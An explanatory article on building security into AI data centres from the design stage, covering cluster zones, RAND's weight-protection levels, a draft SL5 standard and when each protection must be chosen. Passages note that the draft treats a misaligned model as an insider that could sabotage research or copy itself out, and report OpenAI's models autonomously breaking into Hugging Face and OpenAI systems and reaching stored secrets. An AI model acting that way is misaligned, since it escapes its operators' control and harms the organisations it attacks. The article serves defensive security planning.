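# Building security into AI data centres from the design stage

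## What an AI data centre consists of and what needs protecting

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. During training, the computers spend weeks or months adjusting an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The largest models are too big for a single chip, so the operator joins thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, most often graphics processors, or GPUs) with networks fast enough for the chips to work as one machine.

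Engineers who want security built into an AI cluster "from the front end" mean from the design stage, before the cluster takes live work, when its builders choose the site, hardware, wiring and contracts. The phrase is unrelated to the front-end network, which links servers to storage, users and the internet.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes computer security guidelines for the federal government, published it as a first draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It leaves out the building, the power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. It is a good way to learn the vocabulary for the parts it covers, and the easiest way to use it is to follow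 one job through the zones.

### One training job, zone by zone

Suppose a company wants to train a language model with one trillion weights. The job begins in the access zone, which connects the cluster to outside networks. An engineer logs in there, and the zone's servers check their identity and permissions. The training data also enters through this zone, via data transfer nodes, which are servers that move large volumes of data between outside storage and the cluster's own. A data transfer node can read and alter any unencrypted data that passes through it, so an intruder on one could tamper with a training set before it reaches any other machine in the cluster.

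The engineer then submits the job to a scheduler, a program in the management zone that assigns work to servers. Common choices are Slurm, which is widely used in supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which is widely used in cloud computing. The same zone holds user accounts, logs, configuration records and the system images that servers start from. Its programs rarely need to read model weights or training documents, but they determine what software every other server runs, and an intruder who controls that software can read whatever it handles.

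The management zone also extends into each server through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that works even when the server is off. A BMC reads temperature, power draw and fan speed. It can also restart the server, control how it starts up and install new firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. A BMC can therefore change the software that reads the weights, even though it has no need to read them itself. Guo and Tomlinson point out that malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists BMCs among the components through which one compromise can spread across a whole cluster.

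Next the job reaches the computing zone. The newest NVIDIA hardware there is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack (cabinet) of 72 GPUs. Each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to NVIDIA, or about 20.7 terabytes per rack. Each GPU's memory consists of stacked chips in the same package as the processor and can supply up to 22 terabytes of data per second. During training it holds the GPU's share of the weights, the current batch of training data, and the gradients used to adjust the weights. The GPU continually reads and rewrites this data. People with administrative control of the server can ordinarily read and change it too. Confidential computing is designed to prevent their access by running work in hardware-protected memory that the server's owner and operating system cannot read.

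The accelerators have to exchange results constantly because each holds only a piece of the model. Oracle distinguishes three networks in an engineering account of the GPU clusters it rents out. The speeds below are NVIDIA's figures for Vera Rubin, converted to terabytes per second in each direction.

| Network | What it joins | Usual technology | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end network | Servers to storage, users and the internet | Ethernet | Up to 0.1 per DPU |
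| Back-end network | The memories of different servers | InfiniBand, or Ethernet adapted for the purpose | 0.2 per GPU |
| Accelerator interconnect | Accelerators in one server or rack | NVLink | 1.8 per GPU |

The back-end network gets much of its speed from remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server write directly into the memory of another, including the memory of its accelerators. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for such transfers, describes the process. A program first registers a region of memory with its network card, then gives a partner on another server the region's address and a key. The partner's network card can then write directly into the region without involving the receiving server's processor.

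The operating system helps set this up but does not handle the traffic that follows, which makes transfers faster but creates a security problem. A server normally enforces its access rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so those protections do not apply to traffic that bypasses it. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) warned about this in scientific machines. RDMA hardware has its own checks, including the key, but the network cards and switches now have to do security work that the operating system would otherwise share.

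The DPU (data processing unit) in the table is a network card with its own processor. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores and runs networking, storage and security services that would otherwise run on the server's main processor. It can read the unencrypted traffic it carries and change the rules on what the server may reach. This appeals to operators because a customer can have full control of the server without having any control over the DPU. That is NVIDIA's description of its own product, and the separation depends on how secure the DPU's own software and configuration are.

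The training job uses the storage zone throughout its run. The zone holds raw text, images and video in bulk, and its faster systems feed prepared data to the accelerators. The job also periodically saves a checkpoint there, a copy of the training state from which it can resume after a failure. A storage server can read or alter any of this data unless another machine encrypted it first.

When training ends, the finished weights go to the servers that will run the model. The access zone then also contains an AI gateway, which receives customers' requests, routes them to the right servers, counts usage, and filters inputs and outputs. The gateway can read, block or change prompts and answers, but it does not need access to the weights.

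### What came from scientific supercomputing

Most of this design is also found in scientific supercomputers. In 2024, Guo and colleagues divided those machines into the same four zones, with the same login nodes, Slurm, InfiniBand and direct memory access. AI data centres adopted the architecture because they needed thousands of processors to work on one calculation.

AI data centres also inherited some habits of trust from scientific computing clusters. On such a cluster, administrative rights ("root") on one server may extend to all of them, depending on the configuration. The shared file systems mostly leave permission checks to the operating system of each connected machine, so a rogue machine that connects can access all the files. Operators often keep ordinary firewalls out of the path of the data transfer nodes because firewalls would slow transfers. Guo and colleagues judge that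 users may value security only so far as it does not hold up their research.

These were reasonable choices for those machines. According to Oracle, InfiniBand came from environments with many users but a single trusted administration, where nobody expected one user to attack the network. Many of the machines also had no outside connection. Trish Damkroger, who runs the supercomputing business of the manufacturer HPE, told Burt (2026), in *HPE Delivers Upgraded HPC Hardware, Software For Security, Sovereignty, And Multi-Tenancy*, "We are used to being air-gapped."

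Scientific centres also face threats from their own users. The 2024 NIST document treats attacks between users of a shared machine as a major threat, and Damkroger observes that even a national laboratory has different users on one system. Most of the differences between scientific and AI centres are of degree, but they are large, and nearly all of them make the inherited assumptions less safe.

Density is the most visible feature of an AI data centre. Aurora, one of the large American scientific supercomputers, has just over 60,000 GPUs, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that NVIDIA said in December 2026 it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. NVIDIA therefore ships more GPUs each month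 than Aurora contains, though the comparison is rough because the racks go to many buyers and GPUs of different makes are not equal in power. Each GPU runs firmware that someone must check, on networks whose traffic is very hard to monitor at full speed.

Storage also differs. Scientific machines rely on parallel file systems, which spread files over many disks so that thousands of servers can read and write them at once. AI data centres use these too, but keep most of their data in object storage, which has no folders and offers two basic operations, storing an object and retrieving it. Access depends heavily on credentials presented to the storage service, so security relies less on every connected machine behaving correctly, but a stolen credential is more useful to an attacker.

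A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and several containers can share one server and its operating system. Supercomputing centres use containers too, but AI data centres rely on them much more to divide expensive hardware among many jobs. If a hostile program breaks out of its container, it may reach the server and the other jobs running there.

The larger change is in who sends work to the machine. A scientific cluster gives accounts to approved researchers, while an AI service accepts text from the public and feeds it to a model running deep inside the cluster. The operator may also rent capacity to tenants, customers who share the infrastructure and may be business rivals. Some tenants rent "bare metal", a whole physical server with root access. Guo and Tomlinson describe the result as a three-way dilemma in which tenants want their data private, the model's owner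 wants its weights safe, and the operator has to protect the infrastructure from tenants' code. The dilemma mostly disappears when all three are the same company, which is one reason a private training cluster is easier to reason about than a public cloud.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, complicate even the private case. In the interview with Burt, Damkroger worries that an operator can cut a machine off from the outside world and still have agents working inside it, each needing some level of access. Guo and Tomlinson class such agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

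### What there is to protect

The weights rightly get most of the attention, because a thief who steals them can use the result of training without paying for it or repeating any of the work. But protecting only the weights would leave much else exposed.

Training data is expensive to collect and clean, and some of it is personal or confidential. Research methods are a separate asset that includes code, settings and accumulated knowledge of what works. The Foundation for American Innovation calls them proprietary algorithms and lists them alongside weights and data. They are hard to protect because they can be very small. A useful training technique may fit in an email or an employee's memory, so defences that depend on noticing a large transfer will not protect it.

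Another asset is the integrity of the training run, the assurance that the model came from the data and code its developers intended. An attacker could corrupt the data or alter a checkpoint without stealing anything. Faulty chips can do similar damage without an attacker. They sometimes return wrong results with no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption, and Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests. Sabotage that resembled a chip fault could be difficult to recognise.

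Availability matters more in AI training than in most computing because training is synchronous, meaning the accelerators advance in step and wait for one another. One failed server stalls the entire job, as SNIA (2026), a storage industry trade association, explains in a presentation on checkpoints. Hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure. An operator who disconnects a suspicious server may halt thousands of accelerators, and the Foundation for American Innovation says the cost of that lost computing time complicates decisions about containment.

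Once a cluster serves customers, their prompts and documents also need protecting. How much protection each asset needs depends on who might attack it, and NIST's draft gives a long list of threats without ranking them by attacker. Builders cannot get the answer from the widely used security standards either. The Foundation for American Innovation, which studied training centres with a single owner, found that these standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data. It concludes only that the standards were written with other buildings in mind.

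### How large the weights are, and where copies sit

The size of a set of weights is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes. One trillion weights take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each, a common format in training. Scientific programs generally use four or eight bytes per number because simulations need the precision. AI models can work with much less precision, and the latest GPUs support formats of about half a byte, which would bring a trillion weights down to roughly half a terabyte. Smaller formats make a model cheaper to run, but they also reduce the amount of data a thief has to copy.

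A terabyte is about a twentieth of the accelerator memory in a single Vera Rubin rack, and it fits on a portable drive.

Copies of the weights sit in several places at once. The storage zone holds the finished weights as files. Checkpoints are much larger, mainly because they also include the optimiser state, the running records that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. In figures that OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports open-source file systems, presented from a standard storage benchmark, a checkpoint takes up 5.29 terabytes for a model of 405 billion weights and 18 terabytes for one of a trillion. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, includes both the model and the optimiser state in each simulated checkpoint. A thief who only wanted to run the model could discard the optimiser state and keep the much smaller set of weights.

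Lockwood, of the storage company VAST Data, counted over 85,000 checkpoints written by 40 production training jobs, an average of more than 2,000 per job, though operators may delete most of them soon afterwards. Checkpoints create a conflict between protecting two of the assets, the training job and the model weights. Operators want frequent checkpoints in more than one place to keep a job available, but each checkpoint contains a copy of the model, and keeping the weights secret requires as few copies as possible.

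The weights also have to be in accelerator memory whenever the model runs. Four Rubin GPUs can hold a trillion weights at one byte each, with a little room left for working data. A service with many customers will run many such groups of GPUs at once, so the number of copies of the weights in memory grows as more people use the model.

Finally, the weights travel over the network in normal operation. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and improves from the results, one set of GPUs updates the weights while another runs the latest version, so the updated weights must be sent repeatedly from the first set to the second. Licker and colleagues, who work at the AI search company Perplexity, sent a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds, using RDMA to write directly into the inference GPUs' memory. An alarm that went off whenever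 a terabyte crossed the back-end network would therefore be useless, because routine transfers would trigger it. The same volume is easier to notice when it leaves the building. At full speed, one 800-gigabit-per-second link could carry a terabyte out in ten seconds, while a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need more than two hours.

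## Choosing the attacker and the security level

Making a terabyte take two hours to copy protects it from some attackers but not others. A careless criminal may set off an alarm in the first ten minutes, before most of the data has left. An intelligence agency that entered the network a year ago can take the same terabyte in small pieces over several months. A request for a "secure" cluster is therefore too vague for an engineer to design or a supplier to price. The builder has to specify the asset, the attacker and the setting. The setting matters because the same model weights face different dangers during training than when they run behind a public service.

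Such requests usually use terms from a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, on how to protect model weights. RAND defined five classes of attacker and a security level to match each one, from SL1 to SL5.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including government security officials, experts on insider threats and staff of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. With their help it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal the weights. Fifteen are ordinary computer intrusion, such as exploiting out-of-date software, cracking passwords or finding a less protected copy of the weights on another machine. Five are specific to AI. Three involve eavesdropping or reaching a disconnected network, and three go through suppliers. Seven require physical access (the most extreme is a military takeover), and five work on people, for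 example through bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an outsider full remote control of a device.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic protection. Repeated attempts raise the danger, since twenty independent operations, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND generally placed each protective measure in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents, then revised the results with the experts. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

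| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
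| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware caps on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

The classes describe types of operations rather than countries. By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can each run SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, but they give top priority to only a handful of operations. A builder deciding between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to judge how badly a state would want this particular cluster, which is harder than judging whether the state has skilled hackers.

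The number of layers grows so quickly because state attackers hold stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A defence that relies on one product fails as soon as an attacker has a zero-day in that product. For the same reason, RAND moves the most critical checks into hardware at SL4 instead of relying on software alone. This may change how a data centre has to be laid out.

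The higher levels of RAND's scale are less certain than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's definitions also become more cautious at the top. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The levels are based on organised expert opinion, not on attacks against real clusters, and RAND offers them as a starting point that security teams should adapt.

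RAND's 2024 scores are also more than two years old. RAND found eight vectors that were probably feasible only for the two state-level classes of attacker, but other attackers can probably use some of them by now. Nevo, the study's lead author, warns in a later proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) reports that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. A builder who uses the 2024 scores today should expect criminals to manage some attacks that RAND thought only states could carry out, and should leave a safety margin.

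RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage of the training run or the theft of research methods. A laboratory could therefore meet SL4 for its weights while leaving its best methods open to anyone who can see an engineer's screen. RAND chose weights partly because they are easier to defend, because they are large and most people who use them never need to read the whole file. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, makes the same point about size. Research methods have neither advantage. A RAND sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), identifies 44 attack vectors for them and proposes a separate set of five levels. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method.

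### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's description of SL5 relied on some measures that nobody had developed yet. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, has been trying to fill that gap since March 2025. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026 as a preliminary version 0.1. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) was updated on 4 June but is still version 0.1, with 43 controls (individual security requirements) in ten families.

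The attacker in this draft has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. They also have state infrastructure and access that their government has built up over decades, so the $1 billion may understate the attacker's resources. RAND observed that states develop attack tools once and reuse them, which means one more operation costs far less than building the capability from scratch.

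Even so, few AI models would justify that budget. RAND cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. With a billion dollars, a state that had the chips and the know-how could have paid for about a dozen such training runs. SL5 makes sense only for a model whose value to a rival far exceeds its training cost, or one that the rival could not reproduce however much it spent. Thiergart and colleagues accept this. Their main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, where the model could speed up the development of its successors.

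In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that a rival with equally good models has less reason to steal and more reason to sabotage, since a delay of weeks could decide who stays ahead. The draft therefore protects integrity and availability as well as secrecy. It covers the research software and the data entering and leaving the models, along with the weights. It also treats a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to help against such a model, but they have not yet written any specifically for this threat.

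The draft's 43 controls form an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay lists only what has to change or be added, so organisations that already use the catalogue can easily see the difference. This format also makes the draft easy to misread. A company that met only the 43 controls would be well short of SL5, because most of the controls in existing high-security baselines apply too. The Task Force has promised a detailed mapping to those baselines in later versions.

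The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the organisation that hosts the project, gives a range of three to six months. Switching on this quickly requires suitable buildings, hardware and staff to be in place already, so this version concentrates on whatever takes years to prepare. A company can then avoid the daily burden of SL5 until it needs the protection. The risk is that it decides too late, since an attacker with years to work may already be inside.

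Money alone may not buy the full security level. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to withstand a foreign intelligence service without a government's help. They also doubt that anyone can reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker.

### Threat lists from NIST, Lava Labs and OWASP

RAND and the Task Force start from an attacker, while other guides, including NIST's draft SP 800-239, start from the machine and list what can go wrong with it. NIST's computer security staff and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft in response to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson describe the draft as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write, so nobody can comply with it.

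The draft sorts threats and challenges under 14 headings. Many concern deliberate attacks, including tampered hardware, stolen or poisoned data, malicious firmware, and programs that break out of a container. Others concern accidents and legal duties, such as chips that silently miscalculate, daily hardware failures, and privacy laws that require records of where data went. This breadth is useful because RAND's levels omit sabotage, outages and attacks between tenants. But NIST is leaving everything outside the computing environment, including the building and its staff, to a companion project. Although Guo and Tomlinson warn about insiders and tampered components, 12 of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve physical access or pressure on people, and a builder working only from the NIST draft would have little guidance on them.

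The security company Lava Labs has produced a shorter list for AI data centres and ranked it. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* gives its ten "Forge" risks, roughly from most to least severe:

1. Compromised firmware or hardware
2. Weaknesses in the networks and interconnects
3. Poor separation of tenants and unsafe reuse of hardware
4. An insecure management network
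5. A compromised supply chain
6. Insecure building and facility systems
7. Careless handling of data and model files
8. Gaps in certification and in what providers disclose
9. Insecure operational services
10. Slow patching and gaps in vendors' advance warnings

The top five sit below the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. The rest are generally easier to find and fix. Lava Labs blames much of the danger on inherited trust in users and some on the GPU shortage, which leads some buyers to settle for processors with weaker isolation.

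Builders should not treat the ranking as a schedule. Lava Labs puts slow patching last because it is the easiest risk to detect and correct, while RAND requires regular updates at SL1 because unpatched software is among the easiest things to attack. RAND notes that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw whose patch had been available for more than two years. A sensible builder would patch promptly in the first week and still spend most of the design effort on firmware and networks, because mistakes there are much harder to find later.

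OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, has a top ten list for AI data centres and neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs), subtitled "Securing the Layer AI Runs On". Such lists help a customer decide what to ask a provider, but they can't be used to determine how much protection is enough, because that depends on the attacker.

### When the customer, model owner and operator distrust one another

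On shared infrastructure, the attacker may also be a legitimate user with a contract. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records with an AI company's model on a neocloud's servers. The hospital fears that the other two will read the records. The AI company fears that the neocloud's administrators, or the hospital, will copy or tamper with its model. The neocloud fears that a customer's program will break into the servers and attack other customers. Guo and Tomlinson describe this three-way dilemma.

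Some protections make one party safer and another less safe. If the neocloud can inspect everything that runs on its servers, it can look for malicious code, but it can also read the records and the weights. If hardware encrypts the memory so that the neocloud cannot read it, the hospital and the AI company are safer, but the neocloud is less likely to notice an attack that starts inside the encrypted memory. It then has to rely on strict boundaries around each customer and on signals it can still see, such as network traffic.

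A single security level for the whole cluster would hide these conflicts. For each asset, the three parties need to agree on who may read it, who may change it, and which of the other parties it must be protected against. The neocloud might need SL3 protection for the AI company's weights against its own administrators, but have no duty to keep secret a public model that another customer runs on nearby machines.

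### What attackers have taken so far

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Thiergart describes a theft from Google in which an engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design. The engineer was an insider, a type of attacker SL3 is supposed to handle, and many people regard Google as a leader in security.

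Some attackers copy a model's abilities without entering the data centre. In a distillation attack, they send a model huge numbers of questions and train a cheaper imitation on its answers. Guo and Tomlinson point to cases that Anthropic has flagged. Isolated storage and hardware caps do little against these attacks, because the answers leave through the service that customers pay for. The operator has to catch them at the gateway by watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

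The attacker may be an AI model rather than a person. On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own AI models had carried it out, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. Neither report describes a theft of weights, but a thief would want passwords and keys first, so the case is real-world support for the SL5 draft's treatment of models as insiders.

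None of these cases shows a state breaking into a cluster and copying a frontier model. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because government specialists told RAND that victims and agencies had never disclosed the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew about, and most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Operation Aurora is a well-documented precedent, in which attackers used targeted phishing messages to reach the trade secrets of Google and other American companies. The argument for SL4 and SL5 still rests on what states have done to other valuable targets and on testimony that outsiders cannot check. The argument for SL3 is easier to make, because AI companies have already lost documents and models through insiders and leaks.

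### Where the leading laboratories stand

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that require stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities. RAND observed the following year that such policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but had not yet set out concrete security measures. Some companies call their own levels "AI safety levels". Their numbering need not match RAND's, so a company's third level is not necessarily equivalent to SL3.

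Security chiefs from the laboratories have also helped write the SL5 draft, in which Thiergart and colleagues thank Dane Stuckey of OpenAI, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind. Their involvement shows that people responsible for security at these companies take the top level seriously enough to work on it, but it does not commit their employers to reaching it. The acknowledgement also states that contributors do not necessarily endorse the text.

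Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. Her estimate is now a year and a half old, and it was an informal impression from her work with the industry, not the result of an audit. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise judges that current best practice does not reach SL5. It expects AI research to become automated before best practice reaches that level, unless the industry changes course.

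The law is beginning to set a minimum for security. Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that Illinois passed an act in July 2026 requiring large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027.

### A startup and a laboratory choose

A startup might rent 64 GPUs, fewer than one Vera Rubin rack contains, to adapt an openly published model for reading insurance claims. The original weights don't need to be kept secret, since anyone can download them. The startup does need to protect its customers' documents, its adapted model and the computing time it pays for. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to make it a priority. Its realistic attackers are criminals looking for easy targets, other tenants of the same neocloud and perhaps a resentful employee.

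SL2 suits most of that list, but RAND left insiders out of it and warned that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. The startup can borrow a measure from SL3 and require two people to approve any bulk download of customer documents. SL4 would be a poor use of its money because it includes vetting investors and hiring people with experience of intelligence agencies. The startup would reconsider if it won a contract with a defence ministry, because the ministry's enemies would then have reason to attack it.

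The startup does not control much of what even this modest level requires. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes guards and badge readers, 90 days of access records, and secure tracking and destruction of old hardware. A tenant cannot put these in place itself, so the contract has to require them. The startup can also use the Forge list to ask the neocloud whether it checks firmware before handing a server to the next customer, how it separates customers' network traffic, and who can reach the management controllers. If the neocloud has no good answers, the startup does not have an SL2 system, however careful its own staff are. The startup's requirement might read: "Customer documents and our adapted weights must withstand opportunistic professionals and one dishonest employee, on servers we share with other customers."

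A laboratory training a closed frontier model has a much harder choice. States have an obvious interest in its weights, so SL3 leaves a foreseeable gap. SL4 is a reasonable target for the model it is about to train. Whether it needs SL5 depends on how soon its models can automate AI research, which nobody knows, and full SL5 protection would slow its researchers in the meantime. The Task Force proposes keeping the option open and paying early only for what takes years to obtain.

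The laboratory can keep its strictest rules for the systems that hold the weights and let researchers run small experiments under lighter ones, although its most valuable methods will then need their own protection. RAND advises a laboratory still working towards SL3 to make each level work properly before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on any higher-level measure that cannot be finished quickly. The laboratory's requirement might read: "The weights of our next model must withstand standard state operations from the first day of training, and nothing we build or order before then may rule out SL5."

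## Which protections have to be decided before construction

A laboratory that wants to be able to reach SL5 later has to know which early decisions would prevent it. Ordering accelerators that cannot stop the server from reading their memory might do so, because the laboratory will use them for years, whereas it can change a weak password rule in an afternoon.

The central argument for design-stage security is that some protections are very expensive or impossible to add once a cluster is built. A builder should decide on those before construction and can leave the rest until later. This only helps a builder who can tell which protections cannot wait.

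### The last cheap moment for each protection

The rows below on chips, buildings, networks and contracts draw on the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The later rows are ordered by what each protection depends on.

| Last cheap moment | What the builder chooses | What a later change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Years before delivery, while the chip is still in design | Accelerators that can block the server from their memory, prove their identity and resist tampering | Waiting for a later generation of chips |
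| Before buying the land and designing the building | Distance from outsiders, continuous walls, shielding against radio emissions | Emptying and rebuilding rooms, or moving |
| Before ordering switches and laying cable | Separate networks for the most sensitive systems, and which building holds the weights | New cabling and switches, with part of the cluster shut down |
| Before signing purchase contracts | The right to test samples, and security terms that also bind subcontractors | Bargaining with a supplier that already has the order |
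| While the factory builds and ships the hardware | Records of where parts came from, tamper-evident packaging | Inspecting the hardware without the original evidence |
| Before live work starts | Encryption keys and approved software versions | Planned maintenance |
| At any time | Monitoring rules and alarm thresholds | Routine changes |

Chip protections have to be decided first because designers fix a chip's circuits at "tapeout", when they send the finished design to the factory. If a chip lacks the circuits to protect its memory or store a secret key, a software update cannot add them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell buyers to give manufacturers their requirements while the architecture is still under discussion.

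The building is nearly as hard to change after construction. The SL5 draft calls for rooms whose walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier, and every pipe, duct and power cable has to pass through without weakening it. AI racks need a lot of power and cooling, so there are many such openings. A contractor can plan for them at little cost at the design stage, but sealing them around running racks is much harder. A retrofit also can't move the building farther from a public road.

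Planning the network layout partly means deciding where systems will be located. The draft puts every system with direct access to protected weights into a weight enclave, an isolated part of the cluster, and keeps each enclave inside a single facility with no direct network link to any other. A company that already runs one training job across two campuses could not follow this rule without changing how it trains. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rule and list it as an open question.

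Contracts and factory records are much cheaper, but builders can easily miss the chance to arrange them. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that buyers should be able to trace hardware from chip manufacture to installation. It also calls for tamper-evident shipping and mandatory firmware attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of what it is and which firmware it runs. Tamper-evident seals have to be applied before the hardware ships. X-rays and electrical tests can still find some tampering later, but they cannot show who handled a server on its way to the site.

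The protections in the last two rows can wait, and usually should, because the operator will know more about its threats by then. But they still depend on earlier choices, since a key is only as safe as the hardware that stores it, and monitoring software needs a point in the network where it can access the traffic.

A company that leases a finished building is too late to make the decisions in the second row, and perhaps those in the third. It can still choose between buildings and make all the decisions about contracts, records and keys.

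### Why some protections cannot wait

The table is based on four premises: some protections are physical, nobody can influence plans a supplier has already made, an idle cluster is expensive, and controls added late tend to sit above the layer they have to protect. Each is broadly true but has exceptions.

The physical case for deciding protections before construction is strongest for land and chips, and weaker for anything in between, such as racks. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks inside shielded rooms, as a second layer of defence. An owner whose rooms have no shielding could still buy shielded racks later and get part of the benefit, if the floor can carry them and the cooling system can reach inside them.

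Thiergart and colleagues warn that, with suppliers, "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively", because security features in hardware take years to develop. This matters most to the few buyers large enough to influence a roadmap. A startup renting 64 GPUs has to choose among the products on sale, however early it starts planning. For a smaller buyer, early planning mostly means finding out which existing chips have the features it needs, then choosing a provider that offers them.

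Idle time during a retrofit can cost more than the building work. The Foundation for American Innovation cited the cost of lost computing time as an obstacle to containing an intrusion, and a retrofit incurs it too. An owner can reduce the loss by upgrading one section at a time while the others keep working. This suits a service that runs on many small groups of GPUs, but it helps less with a single training job across the whole cluster, which would have to continue with fewer accelerators.

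A security program added after construction and running on the operating system gets its information from the hardware and firmware underneath. If an attacker controls the firmware, the program may receive false information and report no problems. The top five risks in the Lava Labs ranking, reported by SecurityWeek, are all at this lower level. An owner can address the problem by replacing the hardware, but must then pay for the new hardware and accept downtime.

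*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a slide presentation hosted by MIT, takes the same view of whole facilities, concluding that adding controls to a general-purpose design "has limited upside". Its alternative design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site, and it tolerates delays and interruptions. These choices determine what the facility can be used for, so the owner of a busy public cloud could not impose them later and keep offering the same service. The conclusion comes from a design exercise, so it is engineering judgement rather than evidence from an attack.

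The presentation also reports that settling the goals with executives before discussing particular controls took two days instead of two months. If that is typical, some early security work saves time.

### From Multics to "secure by design"

Engineers often trace the idea of building security into systems to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper grew out of Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer drew five design principles from Multics in 1974, and he and Schroeder expanded them to eight the next year. The eight include keeping the protection mechanism small, refusing access by default and giving each program only the privileges it needs.

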